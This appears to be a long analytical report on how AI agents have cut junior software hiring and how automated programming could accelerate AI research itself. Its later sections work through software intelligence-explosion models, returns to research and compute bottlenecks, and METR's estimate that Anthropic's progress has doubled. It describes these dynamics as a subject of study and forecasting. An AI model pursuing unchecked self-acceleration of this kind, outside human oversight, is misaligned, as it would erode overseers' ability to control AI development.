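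Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the change happened because companies hired fewer young people, not because more of them left or lost their jobs.

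Earlier versions of the study emphasised a comparison between young workers in exposed jobs and those in less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month, so a company-wide hiring freeze would affect both groups and cancel out. This gave a relative decline of 13% in July 2025 and 16% that September. With improved data, the within-firm results still showed a relative decline but depended more on the method of analysis, so the researchers now lead with the simpler figure.

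The 19% covers all exposed occupations. For software developers aged 22 to 25, Seldo's blog post on hiring juniors, *A proposal* (2026), gives the usual figure from the Stanford research, with employment nearly 20% below its late-2022 peak. Unlike the 19%, this figure is a simple fall from a peak, and it seems to date from the study's first version in 2025. Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026) gives the same percentage but dates the fall from 2024. The late-2022 date is more likely to be right because it matches the original study.

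Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of AI's effect. One reason for caution is how their results change when they account for other differences between occupations. The table compares employment growth for 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI with growth in the least exposed fifth.

| What the comparison allows for | Gap in employment growth | Standard error |
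|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 points | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 points | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 points | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 points | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 points | 5.7 |

Adjusting for education removes about half of the gap, and after all three adjustments the remaining gap is not clearly different from zero. Graduates may have had a few bad years for reasons unrelated to AI. But adjusting for education could also hide a real effect of AI, if language models are best at the written knowledge that degrees teach. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which slightly favours the second explanation.

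The gap is also larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. This discrepancy matters less for programmers, because *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) traces most of it to education, health care and public administration.

### Senior vacancies, Anthropic's hires and the missing jobs

Employment of young developers has fallen, but demand for developers overall has started to recover. Tech Times UK reports that American software listings on the job site Indeed rose almost 15% from late February 2025 to October 2026, while listings of all kinds fell 7%. Senior roles accounted for 71% of the growth between May 2025 and May 2026. Software listings were still about 27.5% below their pre-pandemic level.

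Beginners have gained little from the recovery. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Young workers were sold the idea that AI would let anyone do the job*, reports that postings for entry-level developers fell 27% in four years, while senior developers' pay jumped. The figures come from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the charity Girls Who Code. The comparison starts near the top of a hiring boom, which makes the fall look worse. But if companies just wanted less software, they would have little reason to pay senior developers more.

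Anthropic's report *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) links a fall in the company's junior hiring to the spread of AI agents, which in August worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026) quotes the main figures: since early 2025, the junior share of technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%, and the junior share of technical staff from 21% to 14%.

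Anthropic may have more junior technical employees than before even though their share fell, because the company also tripled in size. Suppose its technical departments grew at the same rate. For every 100 technical employees at the start, including 21 juniors, there would now be 300, including 42 juniors, which is twice as many juniors as before.

Managers' accounts of their own hiring decisions are more direct evidence. 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告*, a Chinese news article with more detail from the report, describes an internal survey from April 2026. About a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers said they had hired fewer people because of AI. Those are large shares, but most software managers did not report such an effect, even at a company that uses agents about as heavily as any. Anthropic also sells these agents. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report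 on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) relays a Guardian story in which outside researchers questioned the motives behind the report and its framing, shortly before an expected stock market listing.

The drop in hiring extends well beyond programming. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, a group co-founded by a former commerce secretary, estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its growth from 2005 to 2019 would predict. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring, not layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while it barely changed in the economy as a whole.

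The size of the shortfall depends heavily on which past growth trend is extended. *Three Million Missing Jobs*, an earlier estimate by Levanon, the institute's chief economist, extended the faster growth of 2015 to 2019 and found twice as many missing jobs. Neither estimate shows how many of the jobs are missing because of AI, and the November report lists interest rates and pandemic hiring as other possible causes.

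### Other reasons to hire fewer juniors

Part of the decline came too early for agents to have caused it. According to ADP Research, the United States employed fewer software developers in January 2024 than six years before. The AI tools on sale in early 2024 could complete lines of code and answer questions, but they couldn't reliably take a ticket and return a pull request.

Interest rates rose steeply in 2022 and 2023. Software companies often spend money years before they earn it back, so expensive borrowing hurts them more than most companies. The gap for young workers kept widening long after rates peaked, and adjusting for how sensitive each occupation is to rates barely changes it. But that adjustment is the same for everyone in an occupation. Junior hires take longer to pay off than senior ones, so a company short of money might cut junior hiring first, and the adjustment would not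 capture that.

Overhiring during the pandemic is another possible explanation. Many technology companies hired far more people in 2021 and 2022 than they needed, and the beginners from that time now fill the mid-level jobs. The Stanford data weaken this explanation. The gap remains when technology firms are excluded, and young workers in exposed jobs had already returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall was more than a correction.

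A change in American tax law also made programmers more expensive. Starting in 2022, companies could no longer deduct the full cost of developing software in the year they paid it, but had to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and 15 years for work done abroad. In the first year they could deduct only a tenth of the domestic cost. A start-up with $1 million in revenue and $1 million in developers' pay had no profit, but it was taxed on $900,000 and owed $189,000 at the 21% rate. In 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work. The rule may well have reduced hiring from 2022 to 2024, but it applied to senior salaries as well as junior ones, and the gap for young workers kept growing after the 2025 change.

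The fourth possibility is offshoring. A team that works remotely can hire a junior in another country for much less than one in California. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that their main pattern broadly holds when they consider outsourcing, but American payroll records can't show whether a company filled the same junior job in India or Poland. Other countries have their own explanations. In an interview in *What Software Engineering Can Teach Us About AI* (Rodgers, 2026), the head of the coding school Code First Girls says that higher national insurance and new employment rights have made British companies warier of hiring beginners.

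### Studies that find little effect

Several studies have found almost no effect of AI on employment. Lewis Silkin's *Labour market impacts of AI* (2026) summarises a March study by Anthropic, which found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026) compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It detected no effect on employment, but real wage growth in highly exposed occupations was 6.7% lower after 2023.

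These results conflict with the Stanford study less than they seem to. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find no widespread job losses, and workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of their sample. If workers that young make up a tenth of an occupation and their number falls by 11%, total employment falls by only about 1%, which is easy to miss. Unemployment figures can also leave out graduates who take other work or go back to university. The disagreement about pay is harder to explain, since the Stanford researchers found that companies adjusted employment rather than base pay.

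### Data that could separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts something different about which companies should cut junior hiring, and when.

| Main cause | What should happen | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rates | Junior hiring recovers as borrowing gets cheaper, most of all at companies that rely on outside funding | Hiring by age, matched with company finances |
| Pandemic overhiring | Companies that grew most in 2021 and 2022 cut most, then resume | Each company's headcount since before 2020 |
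| US tax rule | Hiring falls from 2022 and recovers after the 2025 repeal, but only for work that the rule covers | Hiring by American companies and similar foreign ones |
| Offshoring | The same companies hire more juniors abroad | Payrolls that cover all countries |
| AI | Hiring falls after a company adopts agents, mostly for work the agents do well | Adoption dates, accepted changes by agents, and hiring by age |

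A study by the economists Lindsey Raymond and Eleanor Wiske Dillon comes closest to the last row. *AI coding tools broke the engineering career ladder* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that they followed 5,414 multinational companies, which employed about 38% of American programmers. A year after a company adopted GitHub Copilot, its quarterly technical hiring was an estimated 29% lower. Much of the reduction was in junior roles with a lot of hands-on coding. They detected no change in the number of technical staff, but this doesn't contradict the fall in hiring. A company with 1,000 programmers that normally hires 30 a quarter would hire about nine fewer after a 29% cut, a difference of under 1% of its staff.

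This is stronger evidence than a comparison of occupations, because the fall follows the company's own decision. But companies choose when to adopt Copilot, and one that plans to spend less on staff may buy it for that reason. A large employer could remove this doubt by giving agents to randomly chosen divisions and tracking whom each hires over the next two years. The trials at Microsoft and Accenture randomised access to Copilot, but their main outcome was pull requests, not hiring.

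### Why hiring and ability can move apart

Even if AI caused the whole decline in junior hiring, that wouldn't show that agents can do a junior's job. If an agent can do half of a junior's tickets, a senior may be able to take on the rest, so the team doesn't replace a junior who leaves. A manager may also leave a vacancy open because they expect agents to do junior work by next summer, whether or not that forecast is right. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites two surveys by the consultancy McKinsey. In the first, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce within a year, but in the next year's survey only 14% said it had.

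The opposite can happen as well, because cheaper software may lead companies to order much more of it. Suppose a program needs only a fraction *h* of the human labour it used to need, and its price falls by the same proportion. The elasticity of demand, *ε*, measures how strongly customers respond to the lower price. Total human work then changes by a factor of

*h*^(1 − *ε*).

If AI halves the labour needed per program, total human work falls by nearly 30% when the price elasticity of demand (*ε*) is 0.5 and rises by 41% when it is 1.5. At exactly 1, extra orders offset the saving and the amount of human work stays the same. This calculation leaves out the cost of the agents, which would keep prices from falling so far.

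Nobody knows the elasticity for software, and informed people disagree about it. The economic historian Carl Benedikt Frey told Rodgers that companies will need far fewer engineers than they have now, because AI mostly automates tasks that already exist. Anna Brailsford, who runs Code First Girls, a business that trains engineers, expects demand for engineers to be higher than ever by 2030, though for people with different skills.

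Juniors may gain less from higher demand for software than programmers as a whole. Once an agent can close ordinary tickets more cheaply than a junior, a company that wants to close three times as many will buy more agent time. Junior employment would then grow only if the extra software created other work that beginners can do, such as investigating customers' complaints or finding out what customers want. That could happen, but we couldn't tell from the total number of developers.

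### Who trains the next senior engineers

A company that stops hiring juniors saves money now and can still recruit seniors that other companies trained. If every company does this, there will eventually be too few seniors. Stokel-Walker quotes the economist Bouke Klein Teeselink, who sees little incentive for any one company to solve the problem, because competitors can hire away the people it trains.

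AI makes this worse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that training a junior costs a company $20,000 more than the junior's work is worth, and a trained engineer who stays is later worth $80,000 to it. Hiring juniors pays off if at least a quarter of them stay. If agents take over the small tickets that used to cover most of the cost, the loss might grow to $50,000, and at least 63% would have to stay. Training would still be worthwhile for the industry as a whole in both cases, because an engineer who leaves is useful to the next employer.

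The shortage could take years to appear, but some effects on training have already begun. A recruiter told Stokel-Walker that senior engineers in Britain are finding it harder to win promotion because they have fewer juniors to mentor. In research on its own staff, Anthropic found that people now take many questions to Claude first, and one employee said juniors came to them less often. Nick Myers, a technology director with 30 years' experience, told Rodgers that he can spot an agent's plausible-looking mistakes only because of that experience. If agents soon become as good as senior engineers at spotting such mistakes, the industry may never need the missing seniors. A company that relies on this is betting on AI progress, and if the bet fails, it will not be able to train senior engineers quickly.

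The proposed remedies differ mainly in who pays. Klein Teeselink suggests pairing juniors who are good with AI tools with engineers who know the business, and asking them to rethink how the team works. This could make a junior worth more from the start, so the employer might not need a subsidy. Code First Girls takes on the risk of a bad hire itself by employing some of the developers it trains and placing them with clients, who can later hire them permanently.

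Shopify now takes more than 1,000 interns a year, about ten times as many as before, and Cloudflare aimed to take 1,111 in 2026. Seldo, who describes both programmes, argues that most companies, especially start-ups, can't afford to do this. Competitors can also hire the best interns once their internships end. Contracts that tie juniors to an employer for several years would prevent that, but they would also trap people in bad jobs and tend to hold down pay.

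Governments could change the incentive by taxing employers and returning the money to those that train juniors. Britain's apprenticeship levy already takes 0.5% of large payrolls and lets employers spend it on training, though a levy would probably have to be higher to make up for losses like those in the example. Juniors could also bear more of the cost by accepting lower starting pay, but the Stanford researchers see little sign of that so far in base pay.

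### More scope for juniors, and a different interview

Felix Rieseberg, who hires engineers at Anthropic, is much more hopeful. In *Hunger beats tenure* (2026), he argues that building anything used to be so expensive that juniors needed years of standing in a company before it would risk money on their ideas. With AI, he says, a junior can build a working prototype in a weekend and show it to the people who decide. He says newcomers also notice problems that everyone else has stopped seeing. He has watched fairly new engineers overtake colleagues who were probably better programmers, and he advises juniors to work on what the business needs instead of their backlog of tickets.

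Another Anthropic study, of sessions with its coding agent, gives this some support. People from every major occupation succeeded at coding tasks nearly as often as software engineers did, and experts in the subject of a task did only modestly better than people with intermediate knowledge. Years of programming experience may therefore matter less than they used to. But the same result means junior programmers now compete with accountants and marketers who can build their own tools.

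Rieseberg's examples are also people who had already been hired by a company where the junior share of technical hires has fallen to 9%. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, draws the opposite lesson in The Decoder's *Anthropic doesn't need junior engineers anymore thanks to AI*, saying the company hires more people with long experience because "the returns on intuition are much greater than before". Both could be right if agents help the most enterprising juniors a great deal and make the average junior harder to justify hiring. In that case, Rieseberg's advice is useful to someone who already has a job but doesn't show that companies will create more junior jobs.

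Employers are also less sure how to choose a junior. In October, Rieseberg stopped giving coding interviews for one team because Claude now does better than people on the small exercises they contain. According to Seldo, Canva replaced its interview on computer science fundamentals with one in which candidates must use AI, Meta did the same with one of its two on-site coding rounds, and Google is testing interviews on understanding existing code. Seldo suspects that junior hiring has collapsed partly because companies don't know how to test for the new job. If so, some of the decline has nothing to do with whether agents can replace juniors.

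Seldo proposes having one language model play a customer with a vague problem and giving the candidate another model to build the solution with. The interviewer watches whether the candidate works out what the customer needs, which is close to what the junior did with the invoice ticket. Every candidate would face the same exercise, as in a structured interview. Seldo cites research in which structured interviews had a correlation of 0.42 with later job performance, compared with 0.19 for unstructured ones. Nobody has yet shown that Seldo's interview predicts job performance.

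Teaching has moved in the same direction. Brailsford told Rodgers that Code First Girls has shifted its focus from writing code perfectly to reading it perfectly. At the University of Birmingham, computer science students used to spend a year learning to program, but the department is redesigning the course because AI now does the programming. It has cut the dissertation from 40 pages to 10 and added a half-hour oral exam to check that students understand their own projects.

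These changes make the employment figures harder to interpret, because payroll records don't distinguish a junior who writes small fixes from one who directs and checks agents. Junior hiring could recover completely even if agents had taken over every ticket that a junior would have been given in 2022.

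## How automated programming can speed up AI development

Most companies that automate programming get cheaper software, but an AI company also gets a faster way to build its next model. If that model is a better programmer, it can speed up work on the one after it, and so on. The size of the speedup depends on how much of AI research is programming and how much computing power limits the rest.

### What programmers do at an AI company

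Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would learn more from the same text if it read easy documents before hard ones. To test this, somebody has to write a program that scores millions of documents for difficulty and sorts them. This program is part of the data pipeline, the software that collects and prepares training data. Somebody also has to change the experiment code so that a small model trains on the documents in the new order. The training infrastructure has to divide the run among hundreds of chips and restart it when one fails. Finally, the team compares the new model with an ordinary one in test environments, which are simulated codebases or workplaces with tasks that a program can score. Companies also use such environments for reinforcement learning, so building more of them gives the next model more to practise on.

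Many of these jobs are no harder than the invoice ticket. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives fixing a broken export button as a typical task for new staff. More experienced people get goals such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and agents already do some of that work. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude took about two hours to trace the fault to one obscure debugging setting, which would normally have taken a person two or three days.

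Automated programming lets an AI company test more ideas in a month, so it finds more algorithmic improvements, which are ways to get the same ability from less training compute. The company can then train a stronger model on the same chips and immediately use it to work on the company's code. Better chips also speed up AI development, but they usually take years to design and manufacture. This is one reason *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on software. The paper's co-authors include the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

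Agents can also make the training code itself run faster. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks it to speed the program up without failing any correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 reached about 3 times the original speed in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times the original speed. Gains on a company's real training code are probably much smaller, because engineers have already tuned it. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve agent found improvements that cut the training time of a language model by 1% (Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*).

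### The part of research that stays slow

Suppose the experiment on document order takes a researcher ten working days. Four go on coding, and six on choosing the idea, planning the comparison and working out what the results mean. If an agent makes the coding ten times faster, the four days become 0.4 and the whole project takes 6.4. The researcher then gets through projects 10/6.4 = 1.56 times as fast. In general, if coding fills a share *s* of research time and becomes *k* times faster,

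speed-up = 1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*).

If coding takes no time, the speed-up reaches the same 1/(1 − *s*) limit that applied to the Microsoft and SAP programmers, which here is 1.67. The 40% figure may be too high. In his conference keynote *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan put coding and debugging at perhaps a third of software work, which would limit the speed-up to 1.5.

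The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and thinking. Researchers who can get code with almost no effort will probably choose projects that need more of it. If they can shift toward such projects to a moderate degree (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), the speed-up rises from 1.56 to about 1.9.

If the mix of research tasks stays fixed, an agent must do at least 90% of researchers' work to make them ten times as fast, and at exactly 90% it would have to do its share instantly. If it did 90% of the work at ten times the speed, researchers would be only 5.3 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds a model around this limit, in which each technical advance makes AI labour cheaper and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Running more copies of an agent adds AI labour but doesn't shrink that share,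 so each extra copy helps less while people remain the bottleneck.

### Experiments need chips as well as people

Faster researchers still have to test their ideas, and each test uses computing power. The simplest model that allows for this gives labour *L* and experiment compute *C* equal weight:

research output = √(*L* × *C*).

If the company has no more chips than before, research output grows with the square root of labour. Four times the labour gives twice the output, and the 1.56-fold increase in labour from faster coding gives 1.25 times the output. Extra labour still helps because the team can plan its experiments better, stop unpromising ones early and catch bugs before they waste a week of computing.

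Models improve through training on more chips as well as through better algorithms. Researchers combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of both. Training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010, and by one estimate algorithms become about 3 times as efficient each year. Multiplying 4.5 by 3 gives 13.5-fold annual growth in effective compute.

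If algorithmic progress runs 1.25 times as fast, algorithms improve by a factor of 3^1.25 (3.95), and effective compute grows 17.8-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the usual way to compare such rates, that is 11% faster. So an agent that made all coding ten times faster, and changed nothing else, would speed up AI progress by only about a tenth.

### Working backwards from a doubling

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) does this calculation in reverse. Her colleagues at METR had estimated that AI progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before, and she asked how much faster the researchers themselves must be working if AI is the reason.

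Doubling the rate means fitting two years of growth into one. With the figures above, effective compute would have to grow 13.5² = 182-fold in a year. Chips would still supply a factor of 4.5, so algorithms would have to supply the other 40.5 instead of the usual 3. That is about 3.4 years of ordinary algorithmic progress in one year. In general, algorithmic progress has to run

2 + (growth from chips)/(growth from algorithms)

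times as fast, with both growth rates on a logarithmic scale. Cotra's own figure is about 2.5 to 3, which is right if algorithms already supply between half and two thirds of the growth. A newer estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, in which algorithms improve 10-fold a year, gives 2.65.

With equal weights, research output grows with the square root of labour, so doubling output takes four times the labour. Cotra widens the range for the increase in output to 2 to 3 times, because both the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are uncertain. That increase would take 4 to 9 times the labour.

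Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose algorithmic progress runs at 2.5 times its old pace for two months. The company has worked through five months' worth of ideas, so it is three months ahead of schedule. Normally it would have spent those three months hiring researchers and buying chips, which would have helped it with the harder ideas that come next. If its staff grows 2.5-fold a year and its experiment compute 3.3-fold, three more months would have multiplied staff by 1.26 and compute by 1.35, or 1.7 combined. AI has to make up for that missing growth too, so the labour needed rises from 6.25 times to about 10.6 times. After another two months at the same pace, it would be about 18 times. Cotra settles on roughly 10 times for late 2026 and says that much more or much less is plausible.

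Cotra compares having ten times the labour to giving each researcher ten days for every day that passes outside. Having ten times as many people would help less, because they would duplicate each other's work and wait for each other's results, and Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have gained as much however many people it hired. Lifland and colleagues put the AI-driven speed-up at 1.7 times, and warn that this is a much bigger change than making employees 1.7 times as productive.

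The result depends most on giving labour and compute equal weight, and nobody has measured the true weights well. If labour counts for two thirds of research output and compute for one third, making algorithmic progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 5 times the labour. If the weights are reversed, it takes 16 to 27 times the labour. The calculation also assumes that the company hasn't found more chips for its experiments. Any extra chips would reduce the labour that AI has to supply.

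### Whether the loop can feed itself

A one-off speed-up would be important, but it would matter more if each improvement made the next one come sooner. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, makes the best-known case that this could happen. It assumes that AI can already do all the research and that the number of chips stays fixed.

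Suppose one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software it runs on. After two months, the same chips can run two AI researchers. Whether the next doubling comes sooner depends on how many papers it takes.

| Doubling | AI researchers | If each doubling takes 3 times as many papers | If each doubling takes 1.5 times as many papers |
|---|---|---|---|
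| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

Progress slows down in the first case and speeds up in the second. The speedup can't continue indefinitely, because it would produce infinitely many doublings within eight months, so physical limits must slow it at some point. Progress stays at a constant rate when each doubling takes exactly twice as many papers as the last.

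Economists express this as the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times software doubles each time the total research to date doubles. Each doubling of software takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long as the one before, so progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. Eth and Davidson's best guess from past data was between 1 and 4. They lowered this to between 0.5 and 2 because a growing supply of chips helped researchers over the period studied, and researchers would not have that help if the number of chips stayed fixed.

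Progress could be fast at first even if *r* is below 1. If software were doubling every month when full automation arrived, and *r* were 0.7, it would improve about 30-fold in the first year.

Chan and colleagues, who include Eth and Davidson, use newer estimates with central values between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI. If those values held and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. But for two of the areas, the 90% range includes values below 1. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who made the estimates, warn in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that their measures of research input and output are very imperfect. For instance, they counted people who had published papers, which could easily miss work in neighbouring fields or at companies that don't publish.

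The loop described so far runs in a company that has automated everything. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether it could already sustain itself while people still do part of the work. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. On past trends, a 15% gain in research productivity eventually makes algorithms about 15% more efficient, enough to raise a model's score by roughly one point. The loop therefore sustains itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

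Between February 2025 and mid-2026, Anthropic's public models gained 16 points, and its staff went from getting no clear benefit from AI to reporting that it made them four times as productive. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point (4^(1/16) = 1.09), so a gain of one point would have led to just under 0.6 of another. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. The figure also covers only labour, and if labour has only half the weight in research, the return falls to about 0.3 of a point. But these are averages over a period in which agents became more useful with each release, so the latest models could be closer to the threshold.

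### Whether computing power is the bottleneck

The square-root model makes a fairly optimistic assumption, that enough labour can make up for any shortage of chips. If labour is harder to substitute for compute, a fixed supply of chips limits how far extra labour can raise research output. With equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even unlimited labour would only double output. Cotra's figure of 2.5 would then be impossible without more chips, however good the agents were. So if METR's estimate for Anthropic is right and AI caused most of the speed-up, chips can't yet limit Anthropic's research quite that strictly.

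Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from how AI companies spent their money. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies responded by buying far more computing per employee, computing and researchers can probably replace each other. Whitfill and Wu got an elasticity of 2.58 from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. At that value and with equal weights, reaching Cotra's factor of 2.5 to 3 would take only about 4.5 to 6 times the labour.

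Whitfill and Wu then counted compute in a different way. Results from a tiny model may not hold for a huge one, so they measured how many experiments each company's research chips could run at close to the size of its best model. The best models were growing so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even as chips got cheaper. By this measure, the same companies appeared to need experiments and researchers in nearly fixed proportions. The estimate of how easily one could replace the other was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but not statistically different from zero. If the proportions are nearly fixed, ten times the labour without more large experiments gives almost no extra progress. The loop could then feed itself only if new ideas became easier to find over time, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

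The data aren't good enough to show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to final training runs and the rest to experiments. If the true ratio stayed constant over the decade, assuming the wrong one does not affect the results, but if it changed, both estimates could be badly off.

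The disagreement is mainly about whether useful experiments need more compute as the best models grow. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. They also expect AI systems doing research to choose their experiments more carefully than people do. But some of the most valuable improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, gives a small advantage that becomes large only when compute is plentiful, so a company that relied on small trials might have overlooked it.

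To find out how much automated programming would speed up its research, an AI company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, automated programming won't achieve much either.

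Training time can also be a bottleneck, because large runs last three months or more and a team can't learn from a model that hasn't finished training. Eth and Davidson argue that a company can use part of each gain in algorithmic efficiency to shorten the next run. If algorithms become 30 times as efficient, the company could train in a third of the time and still have a 10-fold gain left to improve the model. A company in a hurry would probably do this, but it would give up some capability each time.

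### Testing and adoption outside the laboratory

Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that progress inside an AI company matters as much as the other two camps assume. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity, which factories took about 40 years to use well because owners first had to rearrange the buildings and the work. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the essay, explains that in this view new methods lead to products and then to new ways of working, but the methods can only improve with feedback from those later stages. Narayanan told O'Reilly that this would also be true of self-improving AI.

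Narayanan doesn't deny that a company could build a model that designs its successor, and expects such a model to help most with qualities a program can check, such as speed and efficiency. It would help much less with creativity, which nobody knows how to test. Many other goals depend on slow processes outside the company. However quickly an AI designs a new drug, the drug still needs clinical trials, which often take 10 to 15 years.

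Slow adoption in other industries is a less convincing objection to the loop than the argument about chips. An AI company that improves a coding agent doesn't have to wait for hospitals or factories to adopt it. Its own engineers can use the agent the same day, and much of the feedback they need comes from whether code runs. Anthropic also argues that most progress in AI is incremental, with teams scaling something up, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. Agents are already good at much of that work.

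The objection is stronger against the idea that faster AI research means faster progress in everything. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help with AI research from the broad ones that matter to the economy, and allow that a feedback loop could accelerate the first while the second improve at their old pace. Narayanan also reports that over about two years, leading models became far more accurate while their reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. His measure of reliability includes whether an agent gets the same result each time and can tell when it has failed. Both matter a great deal if agents are to run hundreds of experiments unsupervised.

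### What junior-level programming adds, and what needs judgment

An agent that could do only a junior programmer's tickets would speed up AI development even less than the calculation for all coding suggests. If such tickets make up half of the coding, or 20% of research time, doing them ten times faster speeds up labour by a factor of 1.22 and algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.10, and effective compute grows about 4% faster. This estimate leaves out work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as clearing a large backlog of small repairs, though that is different from finding a better training method. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to make them.

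To come close to Cotra's tenfold gain, agents would also have to do most of the work other than programming, which means designing experiments, interpreting the results and deciding what to try next. Even the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder might not be able to do this, because its definition covers only programming.

Anthropic has published some evidence that its models are improving at this kind of work. It selected 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the session up to that point, and asked it to propose the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether Claude's choice was better than the researcher's. Opus 4.5's choice was rated better 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's, five months later, 64% of the time. Because Anthropic deliberately picked moments when the researcher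 had chosen badly, these figures can't show that Claude has better judgment than its researchers, but the improvement between models is more informative.

In another trial, Claude agents studied how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rule, and the method did not carry over cleanly to full-size models.

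According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*, OpenAI's automated intern still needs people to define its tasks, and the company aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can finish in hours or days.

Judgment may be a small part of AI research. Anthropic estimates that setting the direction makes up a single-digit percentage of the work. If the figure is 5%, and agents did everything else instantly, researchers could work up to 20 times as fast, and algorithmic progress could run about 4.5 times as fast on the same chips. This would require agents to run whole experiments reliably.

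## Measuring whether AI development is speeding up

Those calculations show how much automated research could speed up AI development, but not whether it already has. Most of the data that could answer this belong to AI companies, which rarely let outsiders see them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on November 5, is the main exception. It concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it used to, and that AI is probably the main reason. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

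### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse the data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could refuse requests for data. METR did not ask to try Anthropic's unreleased models itself.

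The central measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that since October 2025 the score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, the index rises about as much in one year as it used to in two.

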